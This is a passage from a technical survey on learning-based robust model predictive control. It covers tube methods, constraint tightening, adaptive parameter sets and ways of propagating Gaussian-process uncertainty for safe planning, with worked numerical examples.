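Let $f$ again be the full dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned model, with $\|f(x,u)-\hat f(x,u)\| \le \varepsilon$ wherever the system may go. The planner predicts $z_{k+1} = \hat f(z_k,u_k)$ from the measured state $z_0 = x_0$, while the real system follows $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$ under the same inputs. The deviation $e_k = x_k - z_k$ grows because the model is wrong at the real state, and because the real state already differs from the predicted one:

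$$\|e_{k+1}\| \le \|f(x_k,u_k)-\hat f(x_k,u_k)\| + \|\hat f(x_k,u_k)-\hat f(z_k,u_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L\|e_k\| .$$

Here $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the learned model with respect to the state. Since $e_0 = 0$, repeating the inequality gives

$$\|e_k\| \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) .$$

The states within this distance of $z_k$ at each step $k$ form a *tube* around the plan. If the one-step bound holds for all states and inputs at once with probability 95%, the system's state stays in the tube at every step with at least that probability, because that single event guarantees the bound at every step.

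With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 1.1$, the deviation can reach $0.05 \cdot 15.9 \approx 0.80$ after ten steps and 2.9 after twenty. Suppose the state is a sideways position in a corridor that allows $|x| \le 0.75$. At step ten the tube is wider than the corridor, so no ten-step plan is safe for every possible error, and the planning problem has no solution even if the system starts in the middle.

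Long horizons make this worse. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a neural network approximates a predictive controller, and the approximation error acts as the disturbance. For a horizon of $N$ steps, the permitted error is inversely proportional to a Lipschitz constant raised to the power $N-1$. If the constant is 1.1, going from 10 to 30 steps cuts the permitted error by a factor of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, other things being equal. The growth law is also pessimistic, since it assumes that all errors point in the same direction and that the dynamics always amplify them by the largest factor found anywhere in the domain. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) calls the construction transparent but notes that a global Lipschitz constant can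 make it too conservative.

### Why tubes need feedback

The open-loop tube is so wide partly because it assumes that the controller will apply ten inputs blindly. A predictive controller actually measures the state after every step and corrects its course. To take credit for these corrections, the plan has to include them:

$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k),$$

where $v_k$ is the planned input and $K$ is the gain of an auxiliary feedback controller. For the corridor, take the dynamics $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + u_k + w_k$ with $|w_k| \le 0.05$. With $K = -0.3$ the deviation follows $e_{k+1} = 0.8e_k + w_k$. After ten steps it is at most $0.05 \cdot 4.46 \approx 0.22$, and it never exceeds $0.05/(1-0.8) = 0.25$, however long the horizon. The planner keeps more than two thirds of the corridor.

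The feedback may use part of the available input, here up to $0.3 \cdot 0.22 \approx 0.07$. If the actuator allows $|u| \le 1$, the planned inputs must therefore stay below about 0.93 in magnitude late in the plan.

In a system with several states, a stabilizing $K$ can still let the ordinary distance between two trajectories grow for a few steps before it shrinks. Designers therefore use a weighted distance that shrinks at every step, or compute the shape of the tube exactly. The corresponding property for nonlinear systems is *incremental stability*, which means that trajectories of the same controlled system converge toward each other. Schoellig and colleagues describe it as a way to compare the planned and the perturbed trajectory.

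### Tightened constraints and a robust terminal set

For a linear model $Ax + Bu$ whose error always lies in a set $\mathcal{W}$, the tube consists of the sets

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \{0\}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_i = \mathcal{W} \oplus (A+BK)\mathcal{W} \oplus \dots \oplus (A+BK)^{i-1}\mathcal{W},$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The planner then imposes

$$z_i \in \mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{R}_i, \qquad v_i \in \mathcal{U}\ominus K\mathcal{R}_i, \qquad z_N \in \Omega\ominus\mathcal{R}_N .$$

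The set $\mathcal{X}\ominus\mathcal{R}_i$ contains the points that stay in $\mathcal{X}$ whichever element of $\mathcal{R}_i$ is added to them. Using this set in place of $\mathcal{X}$ is called *constraint tightening*. The terminal set $\Omega$ must be *robustly invariant*, meaning that a terminal feedback law keeps the state in $\Omega$ for every error in $\mathcal{W}$ while satisfying all constraints.

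In the corridor, under the law $u = -0.3x$, the whole interval $|x| \le 0.75$ is robustly invariant, because $0.8\cdot 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.65$. If the error bound were 0.16, the state could reach $0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76$ in one step and leave the interval. With an error bound this large, the feedback law has no terminal set within $|x| \le 0.75$, because the smallest robustly invariant interval is $|x| \le 0.8$.

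These conditions restore the proof of recursive feasibility, which failed when the system missed its predicted state. Suppose the system lands at $z_1 + w$ instead of $z_1$. With the feedback applied, the state $i$ steps ahead in the shifted plan moves by $(A+BK)^i w$. That state was previously $i+1$ steps ahead with margin $\mathcal{R}_{i+1}$, and it now needs only $\mathcal{R}_i$. The difference between the two margins is exactly enough to cover the largest possible move. In the corridor, the margin is 0.09 two steps ahead and 0.05 one step ahead, and the difference of 0.04 equals the largest shift the last error can cause, $0.8\cdot 0.05$. At the end of the plan, the terminal feedback supplies the missing input, and robust invariance ensures that the new endpoint is allowed.

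If the true errors reach 0.08, the deviation can approach 0.4 instead of 0.25. A single error above the bound is often harmless, because the margins allow for a sequence of worst-case errors. But the proof no longer holds from that step on, and the system may leave the corridor if its plan runs along the edge of the tightened constraints.

### One model for performance and another for safety

If the tube depends on the learned model, a bad update can endanger the system as well as slow it down. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, avoid this by keeping two models:

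- The *performance model* is $Ax + Bu + \mathcal{O}_n(x,u)$. The correction $\mathcal{O}_n$ can come from almost any regression method and may change at every time step.
- The *safety model* is the fixed linear part $Ax + Bu$, together with a set $\mathcal{W}$ that contains its error everywhere within the constraints.

The planner applies each candidate input sequence to both models. It computes the cost from the performance model and checks the tightened constraints on the safety model. The feasibility proof does not use $\mathcal{O}_n$, so the constraints hold even if the regression's output is badly wrong. Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning filter on a quadrotor unstable, and the controller still kept the aircraft from crashing into the ground. With a working filter, the quadrotor caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

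The disadvantage is that the margins never shrink. According to Aswani and colleagues' convergence theorem, sufficiently rich data make the inputs approach those of a controller that knows the true dynamics, but that controller's constraints are still tightened by the original $\mathcal{W}$. They defend the choice with a worst-case argument. If the correction is known only to lie in some set $\mathcal{P}$, the learned model could be wrong by anything in $\mathcal{W}\oplus\mathcal{P}$, so checking constraints on it would require a wider tube than no learning at all. This is right for a regression without an error bound, but the scheme cannot take advantage of a valid, tighter bound for the learned model when one is available.

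The guarantee also depends entirely on $\mathcal{W}$. Aswani and colleagues argue that assuming such a set is not restrictive, because any continuous error is bounded on a bounded domain. This shows that some $\mathcal{W}$ exists, but an engineer still has to find its size. They suggest using the residuals from fitting the model, which give little information about regions without data. In their simulation of a jet engine compressor, they knew the true equations, so they could bound the linearization error mathematically, and then added a subjectively chosen margin. Their controller settled faster than linear MPC and just as well as nonlinear MPC with the true equations, but took 0.9 s per step, compared with 0.3 s for linear MPC and 0.4 s for nonlinear MPC.

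They also report that learning-based control of a room's air conditioning cut energy use by up to 30% on warm days and 70% on cooler days. The baseline was the room's existing thermostat control, so the figures don't show how much of the saving came from learning.

### Tubes that depend on the state

A single $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst point in the domain, although learned models tend to be much more accurate near their data. Soloperto, Müller and colleagues addressed this case in *Learning-based robust model predictive control with state-dependent uncertainty* (2018). The basic idea is to replace $\varepsilon$ with a function $\eta(x)$ and let the tube's radius $s_k$ follow the plan:

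$$s_{k+1} = \rho\, s_k + \max_{\|x-z_k\|\le s_k} \eta(x),$$

where $\rho$ is the effective constant under feedback. The maximum is necessary because the real state can be anywhere in the tube, including places where the model is worse than at $z_k$.

Suppose in the corridor $\eta$ is 0.01 near the data and rises by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, up to a limit of 0.05. If the plan stays near the data, $s_{k+1} \le 0.85 s_k + 0.01$, and the radius remains below $0.01/0.15 \approx 0.07$. A constant bound would have to be 0.05 everywhere, which would raise the limit on the radius to 0.25. Because the tube now depends on the plan, the solver has to compute both together. This dependence also steers the plan away from regions with little data, where the wide tube rules out plans near a constraint. Common choices for $\eta$ are the standard deviation of a Gaussian process and the disagreement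 among the networks in an ensemble.

### Shrinking the parameter set online

When the unknown part of the dynamics is a fixed vector of parameters $\theta$, such as a mass or a braking rate, measurements during operation can rule out values. Mesbah, Wabersich and colleagues, in *Fusion of Machine Learning and MPC under Uncertainty*, describe the set of parameters that are consistent with all data up to time $k$:

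$$\Theta_k = \{\theta : \text{for every } j < k \text{ some } w_j \in \mathcal{W} \text{ gives } x_{j+1} = f(x_j,u_j,w_j,\theta)\} .$$

This is *set-membership* estimation again, now for parameters instead of function values. Suppose the car's braking rate lies between 4 and 6 m/s², and a sensor reports the speed lost in 0.1 s of full braking with an error of at most 0.02 m/s. A reading of 0.43 m/s means that the rate is between 4.1 and 4.5 m/s². A second reading of 0.40 m/s means that it is also between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s², so the rate must be between 4.1 and 4.2 m/s².

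An update like this can destroy recursive feasibility if the controller keeps only the newest interval. Suppose the car is now 12.3 m from the wall at 10 m/s. With a worst-case braking rate of 4.1 m/s², it can stop in 12.2 m. If the newest interval has a worst case of 3.8 m/s², stopping requires 13.2 m, and the controller has no feasible plan even though the car itself hasn't changed. Intersecting each new interval with the old one avoids this by making the parameter sets *nested*, $\Theta_{k+1} \subseteq \Theta_k$. A plan that was safe for every parameter in the old set is then safe for every parameter in the new one, so the shifted plan remains available as a candidate.

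The exact set $\Theta_k$ becomes more complicated with every measurement, so practical schemes replace it with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. The smallest box around the intersection of the old box and the set of parameters consistent with the new data still lies inside the old box, so the sets remain nested. Mesbah and colleagues note that controllers often predict the cost with a single estimate of $\theta$ and use $\Theta_k$ for the constraints, the separation that Aswani and colleagues proposed.

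Nesting also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose the true rate is 4.1 m/s² and one sensor error is 0.035 m/s instead of the allowed 0.02. The reading is then 0.445 m/s, and the controller sets its lower bound on the rate to 4.25. It underestimates the stopping distance from 10 m/s by 0.4 m, and no later intersection can restore 4.1. A later reading may produce an empty intersection and expose the false assumption, but possibly only after the car has passed its last chance to brake. Brakes that fade with heat cause the same problem, because the method assumes that $\theta$ is constant.

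A tube that covers all of $\Theta_k$ can still be wide when the unknown term is large. In *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty*, Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2021) have the controller estimate the unknown term and cancel as much of it as possible through the input. Full cancellation requires *matched* uncertainty, which enters the dynamics through the same channels as the input. An error in the throttle gain is matched, but a crosswind on a drone is unmatched because the drone must tilt before it can push sideways. Their method handles both kinds and guarantees constraint satisfaction with high probability.

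### Planning with what the controller will learn

Most adaptive schemes use the current parameter set for the whole horizon, even though some future learning is certain. For example, any speed reading after the first 0.1 s of braking will leave a parameter interval at most 0.4 m/s² wide. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) builds this guaranteed learning into the tube with a method named A-SLS.

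A-SLS corrects the estimate by a gain $\kappa$ times the difference between measurement and estimate. For a single parameter that the system measures directly, the estimation error then obeys

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,e_t - \kappa\,\nu_t,$$

where $\nu_t$ is the bounded measurement error. For the car, $|e_0| \le 1$ and $|\nu_0| \le 0.2$. Their formula for the gain gives $\kappa \approx 0.96$, and the new limit on the error is $0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23$. The actual reading does not enter this calculation, so the planner can forecast the limit before the car brakes. The width of the parameter set never grows, but its centre moves, so these sets need not be nested. A-SLS instead treats the future shift of the estimate as one more bounded disturbance in the plan. Srinivasan and colleagues state that adding a robust terminal set and a shifted candidate plan from earlier work would give recursive feasibility.

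The method also uses *system-level synthesis*, which optimizes the feedback gains together with the trajectory instead of fixing one $K$ in advance. The same disturbance pushes the state and corrupts the parameter estimate. A-SLS accounts for this link, because treating the two effects as independent would widen the tube needlessly.

In simulations of a simple car, the position tube from A-SLS had 18% of the volume of a non-adaptive version's tube when the uncertainty was matched, and 53% when it was unmatched. On a planar quadrotor, A-SLS took a median of 5.5 ms per plan, within the 50 ms available, while the method of Sinha and colleagues took 188 ms and another adaptive scheme took 887 ms. Those two methods intersect their parameter sets and ended with sets about 20 times smaller, so A-SLS gives up some accuracy in its parameter set.

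In a simulation of a 12-state quadrotor, active learning cut the average final distance to the goal from 3.4 cm to 1.2 cm. The disturbance bound was smaller at higher altitudes, and an extra cost term rewarded informative measurements. The planner then chose a higher route.

Srinivasan and colleagues also flew a 35-gram Crazyflie drone 15 times with a wrong initial estimate of its acceleration per unit of thrust. The controller started from 13.5 and assumed a range of 11.5 to 15.5, while they had measured 12.26. The drone therefore produced too little lift and sank at first, but the estimate converged after about 0.55 s and the drone recovered its altitude. It reached the goal in all 15 runs and respected the thrust limit, with a median planning time of 8.2 ms.

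In their hardest simulation, Srinivasan and colleagues controlled a four-legged robot with 61 states and eight unknown joint dampings, and deliberately let the model errors exceed the assumed disturbance bounds. A-SLS succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, while the non-adaptive version remained stable in 24. No guarantee applies to these runs, but they suggest that correcting the estimate gradually tolerates a violated bound better than intersection, which can permanently exclude the true parameter. Srinivasan and colleagues also make this argument, but they did not run an intersecting method on the robot.

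### Tubes for neural models

Fast tube methods for nonlinear systems usually linearize the model along the plan, which adds error. In simulations of the simple car with unmatched uncertainty and adversarial disturbances, the car left the tube at 2.2% of steps when A-SLS was used without a bound on the linearization error. With the method of Sinha and colleagues, the system left the tube at 4.5% of steps in a similar test. However, they designed the method for systems whose known part is linear, so the test did not meet its assumptions.

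The linearization error depends on the width of the tube, and the width depends on the error. If the second derivative of the dynamics is at most $H$, Taylor's theorem limits the error at deviation $s$ to $\tfrac12 H s^2$. In the corridor, the long-run radius must then satisfy

$$s = 0.8s + 0.05 + \tfrac12 H s^2 .$$

For $H = 0.2$ the solution is $s \approx 0.29$ instead of 0.25, and for $H = 0.4$ it is $s = 0.5$. No solution exists for any larger $H$, so the computed tube grows without limit.

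For a neural network, a crude limit on the second derivative would often put the tube in this last category. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, instead use neural network verification software, which encloses the network's output between two linear functions over a small region around each planned state. Comparing these functions with the linearization gives a proven error bound. Because the bound is differentiable, the solver can steer the trajectory toward regions where the network is closer to linear. The calculation runs in parallel on a graphics processor and handles models with up to 168 states, at up to 67 plans per second. One test used a network that predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it, and all simulated runs stayed inside the tubes.

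The verifier compares the network with the network's linearization, not with the physical system. The disturbance bound therefore has to include the network's prediction error, and Fang and colleagues take this bound as given.

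## Carrying Gaussian-process uncertainty along a predicted trajectory

Gaussian process (GP) regression provides the error bound $\beta\sigma(x)$, except that $\beta$ depends on an unknown limit on the RKHS norm. The bound covers only one step, but a fifty-step plan requires a bound that covers all fifty. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, list extending the bound to multiple steps as one of the three main challenges of GP-based predictive control, along with the computation required for regression on large data sets and closed-loop safety.

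Most of these controllers split the dynamics into a known part $h$ and an unknown part $g$:

$$x_{k+1} = h(x_k,u_k) + B_d\,\big(g(x_k,u_k) + w_k\big).$$

The GP learns $g$ from the differences between the measured next states and those predicted by $h$, and the matrix $B_d$ selects the states that $g$ affects. For example, a drone's position follows directly from its velocity, so the GP only has to learn the forces.

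After one step the state is uncertain, so the GP has to make its second prediction at a random input. The resulting distribution is not Gaussian and generally has no exact formula. The errors at different steps are also related, because $g$ is the same function throughout. If the GP underestimates $g$ at one state, it probably also underestimates $g$ at the next state, which is usually close by.

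Ignoring this relation can make a prediction too narrow, as when a planner treats a car's constant braking error as independent noise at each step. It can also make a prediction too wide. Suppose a system overcorrects according to $x_{k+1} = -0.9x_k + g$, where $g$ is an unknown constant with $|g| \le 0.05$. Starting from zero, the state stays within 0.05 of zero, because the factor of $-0.9$ reverses the effect of earlier pushes, which then partly cancels the next one. A worst-case method that lets the error change sign at every step has to allow for deviations of up to 0.5.

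One way around the problem is to train a separate GP for each number of steps ahead, so that no prediction feeds into another. But each GP must then take the current state and the whole control sequence up to its step as input. With six states and two controls, predicting 20 steps ahead means learning a function of 46 variables.

### Linearised mean and covariance

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, approximate the state, the input and the unknown term as jointly Gaussian at every step. The planner then only has to carry a mean $m_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. If it replaces $h$ and the GP mean $\mu$ by their tangents at the current mean, the update is

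$$m_{k+1} = h(m_k,v_k) + B_d\,\mu(m_k,v_k),$$

$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A_k\Sigma_kA_k^\top + B_d\left(\sigma^2(m_k,v_k) + \sigma_w^2\right)B_d^\top .$$

Here $v_k$ is the planned mean input, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $A_k$ is the slope of $h + B_d\mu$ with respect to the state, including the effect of a fixed feedback gain. The first term of the covariance carries the old uncertainty forward, and the second adds the GP's uncertainty at the new point.

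A version that needs less computation evaluates the GP at the mean and leaves the slope of $\mu$ out of $A_k$. Hewing and colleagues warn that this can severely degrade the prediction. In a one-dimensional example, the known part has slope 1, the GP mean has slope 0.2, and each step adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.05. After ten steps, the full update gives a standard deviation of 0.46, while the simpler one gives 0.16. If the slope of the GP mean is −0.2 instead, the full update gives 0.08, so the simpler version is too conservative.

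The covariance determines how far the plan must stay from a constraint. To satisfy $x \le 0.75$ with 95% probability, a Gaussian state's mean has to stay at least 1.64 standard deviations below the limit. In the example with slope 0.2, this margin is 0.76 under the full update and 0.26 under the one that takes less computation. These chance constraints apply to each step separately, not to the whole drive.

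The main attraction is speed, though Schoellig and colleagues note that propagating the covariance adds considerably to the computation needed for the optimisation. For a system with six states, it adds 21 numbers at every step. Hewing and colleagues reduced the computation for the GP itself with a sparse approximation, which summarises the data by a small set of *inducing points* that the controller reselects to suit the current plan. They could then replan every 20 ms on remote-controlled race cars, and reported better performance and safety than with the nominal model alone. To their knowledge, this was the first hardware implementation of GP-based predictive control on a system of such complexity at that rate. In 2019, Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues applied the approach to a full-size driverless race car in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* and reported 10%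 shorter lap times.

Those results show that the approximation can work well on a real track, but Hewing and colleagues say they gave up strict guarantees for computational speed. The tangent may fit poorly when $\Sigma_k$ is large. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* that the update assumes GP errors at successive steps are independent. The update adds $\sigma^2$ at each step as if epistemic uncertainty were fresh noise, which is the mistake in the braking example.

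### Moment matching

A tangent ignores everything about the GP mean except its slope at one point. *Moment matching* instead averages over the whole distribution of the state. For $x \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)$ and a fixed input, the mean and variance of the unknown term are

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\mu(x)], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)] + \mathrm{Var}[\mu(x)] .$$

The variance has one part for what the GP doesn't know at each possible state and another for not knowing which state the system will be in. If the known part is linear with matrix $A$, the state's covariance then follows

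$$\Sigma_{k+1} = A\Sigma_kA^\top + A\,C_kB_d^\top + B_dC_k^\top A^\top + B_d\left(\mathrm{Var}[g(x_k)] + \sigma_w^2\right)B_d^\top,$$

where $C_k$ is the covariance between $x_k$ and $\mu(x_k)$.

With a squared-exponential kernel these averages have closed forms, because the kernel has the same shape as the Gaussian density. In one dimension, with length scale $\ell$ and a state of standard deviation $s$, each kernel bump averages to

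$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x_i)] = \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(m-x_i)^2}{2(\ell^2+s^2)}\right).$$

Suppose the GP mean is a single bump of height 1 with $\ell = 1$, and the state is centred on its peak with $s = 1$. The tangent at the peak is flat, so linearisation predicts a value of 1 with no spread from the uncertain state. The exact average is 0.71, and the uncertain state contributes a standard deviation of 0.28.

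Moment matching gives the exact mean and variance for one step from a Gaussian state, but the planner then replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian and repeats the calculation. If half of the probability passes an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the matched Gaussian is centred on the obstacle. The planner also still treats errors at successive steps as independent. These approximations make it as hard to derive a safety guarantee from moment matching as from linearisation.

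### Worst-case ellipsoids

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the distribution with a set that must contain the state. They published a first version of the method as *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018). The system is deterministic, so all uncertainty is epistemic, and the GP's error bound $\beta\sigma$ has to hold with probability $1-\delta$.

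The set at each step is an ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$. Let $l$ be the largest distance from $p$ to a point of the ellipsoid.

1. Move the centre to $h(p,u) + \mu(p,u)$.
2. Push the ellipsoid through the linearised known part, which changes its shape matrix to $AQA^\top$.
3. Bound everything that this leaves out, for each state component, by
$$\tilde d = \beta\sigma(p,u) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l^2 + L_g\,l .$$
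4. Enclose the resulting box in an ellipsoid, add it to the one from step 2, and enclose the sum in a new ellipsoid.

The three terms of $\tilde d$ account for the GP's error at the centre, the curvature of the known part ($L_{\nabla h}$ is a Lipschitz constant of its gradient), and the change in $g$ between the centre and the rest of the ellipsoid. If the GP bound holds, the real state stays inside the ellipsoid at every step. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this is true of all steps in the sequence together.

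The proof adds a margin at each stage, and the margins compound. Even the smallest ellipsoid around a six-dimensional box has 17 times the volume of the box. The term $L_g l$ enlarges the bound for any nonzero slope of $g$, including one that stabilises the system. In one dimension, suppose the known part is linear with slope 1 and $g$ has slope −0.2, so the real system multiplies deviations by 0.8 at each step. With $\beta\sigma = 0.05$, the radius still follows $r_{k+1} = 1.2\,r_k + 0.05$ and reaches 1.3 after ten steps.

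Koller and colleagues' second version reduces this loss by linearising the GP mean as well. The remainder then contains the slope of $\sigma$ instead of the slope of $g$. If the GP has learned the slope of −0.2 and $\beta\sigma$ changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the radius follows $r_{k+1} = 0.9\,r_k + 0.05$ and reaches 0.33. This version also needs Lipschitz constants only for $h$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which are all known. Feedback in the plan shrinks the ellipsoids further, as it does in tube MPC.

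The controller computes two plans that share their first input. A *performance trajectory* pursues the task, using one of the approximations that take less computation. A *safety trajectory* uses the ellipsoids and must end in a safe set, where a backup controller can keep the system within its constraints. If the solver later fails to find a new safety trajectory, the controller can follow the rest of the old one to the safe set. Koller and colleagues tested the scheme by exploring the dynamics of an inverted pendulum and on a reinforcement learning task with a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. Planning a safety trajectory was important for avoiding crashes, and planning a performance trajectory was important for solving the task.

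The ellipsoids allow for the worst-case GP error at every step, although no single fixed function could produce most of those error sequences. In later tests, the ellipsoids became unusably large within seven to fourteen steps.

### Sampling whole functions

A planner can account for $g$ being the same function at every step by drawing entire functions from the GP posterior and following each one along the horizon. Each draw $g^n$ gives one trajectory that preserves the correlations between steps. Prajapat and colleagues formulated such a controller in 2024, in which a single input sequence must satisfy the constraints for every function within the GP's confidence bounds. Because there are infinitely many such functions, the controller uses a finite number of samples.

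Because a computer cannot store a random function at every point, it generates only the values it needs, one at a time. It draws $g$ at the first state, adds the value to the data as a noise-free measurement, and draws the next value from the updated GP. Suppose the system is far from any data, where the standard deviation is 1, and two successive states are a tenth of a length scale apart. If the first draw is 1, the second has a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A method that treats the two draws as independent would use a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the second.

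The solver, *sequential quadratic programming* (SQP), improves the plan by solving a series of simpler approximate problems, visiting new states in each iteration. Prajapat and colleagues therefore keep the earlier draws, so that each sample remains one consistent function, and draw both slopes and values, since the solver uses both. On a simulated pendulum, the resulting sets were more accurate than both the ellipsoids and the linearised covariance.

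The 2024 version had no theorem on how many samples suffice, and it was not recursively feasible. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, supply both. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of $N$ sampled functions lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true $g$ everywhere, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\left(1-e^{-(C+\varphi)}\right)} .$$

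The *small-ball exponent* $\varphi$ is defined so that a function drawn from the prior stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero everywhere with probability $e^{-\varphi}$. It grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The samples have to land near the true function, which differs from the posterior mean, and the constant $C$ accounts for this shift. $C$ is an upper bound on half the squared norm of the difference between the two, and users can compute it from the data and the assumed norm bound $B$.

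The formula follows from these two quantities. One sample lands within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $e^{-(C+\varphi)}$, so all $N$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-e^{-(C+\varphi)})^N$, which the formula keeps below $\delta/2$. The other $\delta/2$ covers the chance that measurement noise makes $C$ too small.

For $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives a sufficient sample size of about 784 if $C+\varphi = 5$ and about 17 million if $C+\varphi = 15$. Lowering $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$ multiplies either number by only 2.7, as does adding 1 to $C+\varphi$. The norm bound $B$ has a much larger effect, because $C$ contains $B^2/2$. Raising $B$ from 2 to 4 adds at least 6 to $C$, which multiplies the sample size given by the formula by at least 400. An engineer who picks a generous $B$ to be safe may therefore need too many samples for the method to be practical.

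The known upper bound on $\varphi$ also grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks when the GP depends on more variables. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 1.7 with two variables and by 9 with eight. But the theorem does not require the true dynamics to be a draw from the GP, whereas the scenario approach assumes that the samples and the true dynamics come from the same distribution.

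Nobody knows which sample is the good one, so the reachable set is the union of a ball around every sampled trajectory. After $k$ steps the radius of each ball is

$$\|B_d\|(\varepsilon+\bar w)\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}),$$

where $\bar w$ bounds the noise and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. This is the tube formula for a one-step error again, but the error is now the small tolerance plus the noise instead of the GP's whole uncertainty.

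### Discarding falsified samples

Replanning can break the proof of recursive feasibility, a problem that ordinary tubes don't have. When the system reaches its next state, a poor sample may predict a completely different future from there than it did one step earlier. The shifted old plan can then violate a constraint for that sample.

Prajapat and colleagues solve this by removing such samples. After each step the controller predicts again with every remaining sample, starting from the new state and using the shifted old inputs. It keeps sample $n$ only if

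$$\|x^n_{i|k+1} - x^n_{i+1|k}\| \le c_i \quad\text{for every step } i \text{ of the horizon},$$

$$c_i = L^i\,\|B_d\|(\varepsilon+\bar w) + 2\|B_d\|\,\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{i-1}).$$

Both predictions are for the same time, so the rule limits how much a sample's forecast may change. A sample within $\varepsilon$ of the truth always passes, because its forecast for the next state was wrong by at most $\|B_d\|(\varepsilon+\bar w)$ and the formula bounds how far that error can spread. Any sample that fails is therefore more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth.

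The planner follows this rule by tightening the constraints at step $i$ by $c_0 + \dots + c_{i-1}$. For example, if $\|B_d\| = L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \bar w = 0.01$, then $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the margins one, two and three steps ahead are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. After the next measurement, a state that was three steps ahead is two steps ahead, so its margin shrinks by 0.06. The state itself moves by at most $c_2 = 0.06$ under any remaining sample, so the shifted plan still satisfies the constraints for all of them. A terminal set that is invariant for all sampled functions provides the last input. Since the good sample is never discarded, the true system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

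This depends on $L$ and $\bar w$ as well as $B$. If one gust exceeds $\bar w$, the rule may permanently discard the good sample. The parameter sets in robust adaptive MPC, which only shrink, have the same weakness.

In a simulated lane change, Prajapat and colleagues compared the sampled sets with Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids. They trained the GP on 45 noise-free measurements to predict how the car's motion depends on its heading and steering angle. They tested 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples over a horizon of 51 steps of 60 ms each. The sampled set became narrower with more samples, and with enough of them it stayed within the track. The ellipsoids grew exponentially, were extremely conservative within 14 steps, and then became too large for numerical computation. The comparison covered predicted sets for one fixed input sequence with almost no noise ($\bar w = 10^{-6}$), and no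 controller replanned with 20 million samples.

Their closed-loop test used a simulated pendulum, with 36 measurements, $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Seventy samples were enough under the bounded-noise version of the formula, which has $\delta$ in place of $\delta/2$. This corresponds to a $C+\varphi$ of only about 2.4. The controller brought the pendulum upright and satisfied all constraints. One SQP iteration took about 105 ms on a server processor with a high-end graphics card, seven times the 15 ms time step. They estimated $\varphi$ by counting samples and designed the terminal controller from 100 sampled functions, so the 99.9% guarantee depends partly on numerical estimates.

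### Updating the GP while the controller runs

Sampling keeps the initial GP fixed and only removes functions from the list. A controller that adds new measurements to the GP during operation has the same nesting problem as set-membership estimation, because the new confidence band may not lie inside the old one. For example, if the GP first bounds $g$ at some state between 0.1 and 0.5, and after more data between 0.3 and 0.6, the new band includes values above 0.5 that the old one excluded.

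In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025) keep GPs from successive times and intersect their bands. In the example, $g$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The intersection contains the true function with the stated probability because the underlying error bound holds for all sample sizes at once.

The planner also needs a single function $\bar g$ for its nominal prediction. If it switched to the newest GP mean, the old trajectory would no longer satisfy the model's equations. Dubied and colleagues therefore let the solver choose a weighted sum of all stored means,

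$$\bar g = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mu_i .$$

In the example, the old means and bounds give $\bar g = 0.3$ with an error of at most 0.2. The solver can still choose this estimate with the same error bound after the update, so the shifted plan remains feasible. It can also reduce the error bound to 0.1 by giving the old mean of 0.3 a weight of one third and the new mean of 0.45 a weight of two thirds, which yields $\bar g = 0.4$.

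For the tube they return to worst-case propagation, but without ellipsoids that have to be recomputed at each step. Before operation, they find a *contraction metric*, which is a way of measuring distance under which a feedback law pulls neighbouring trajectories together at some rate $\rho$. The tube then needs only one number, its radius $s$, which changes according to

$$\dot s = -(\rho - L_G)\,s + G_M\,w(z) + E_M .$$

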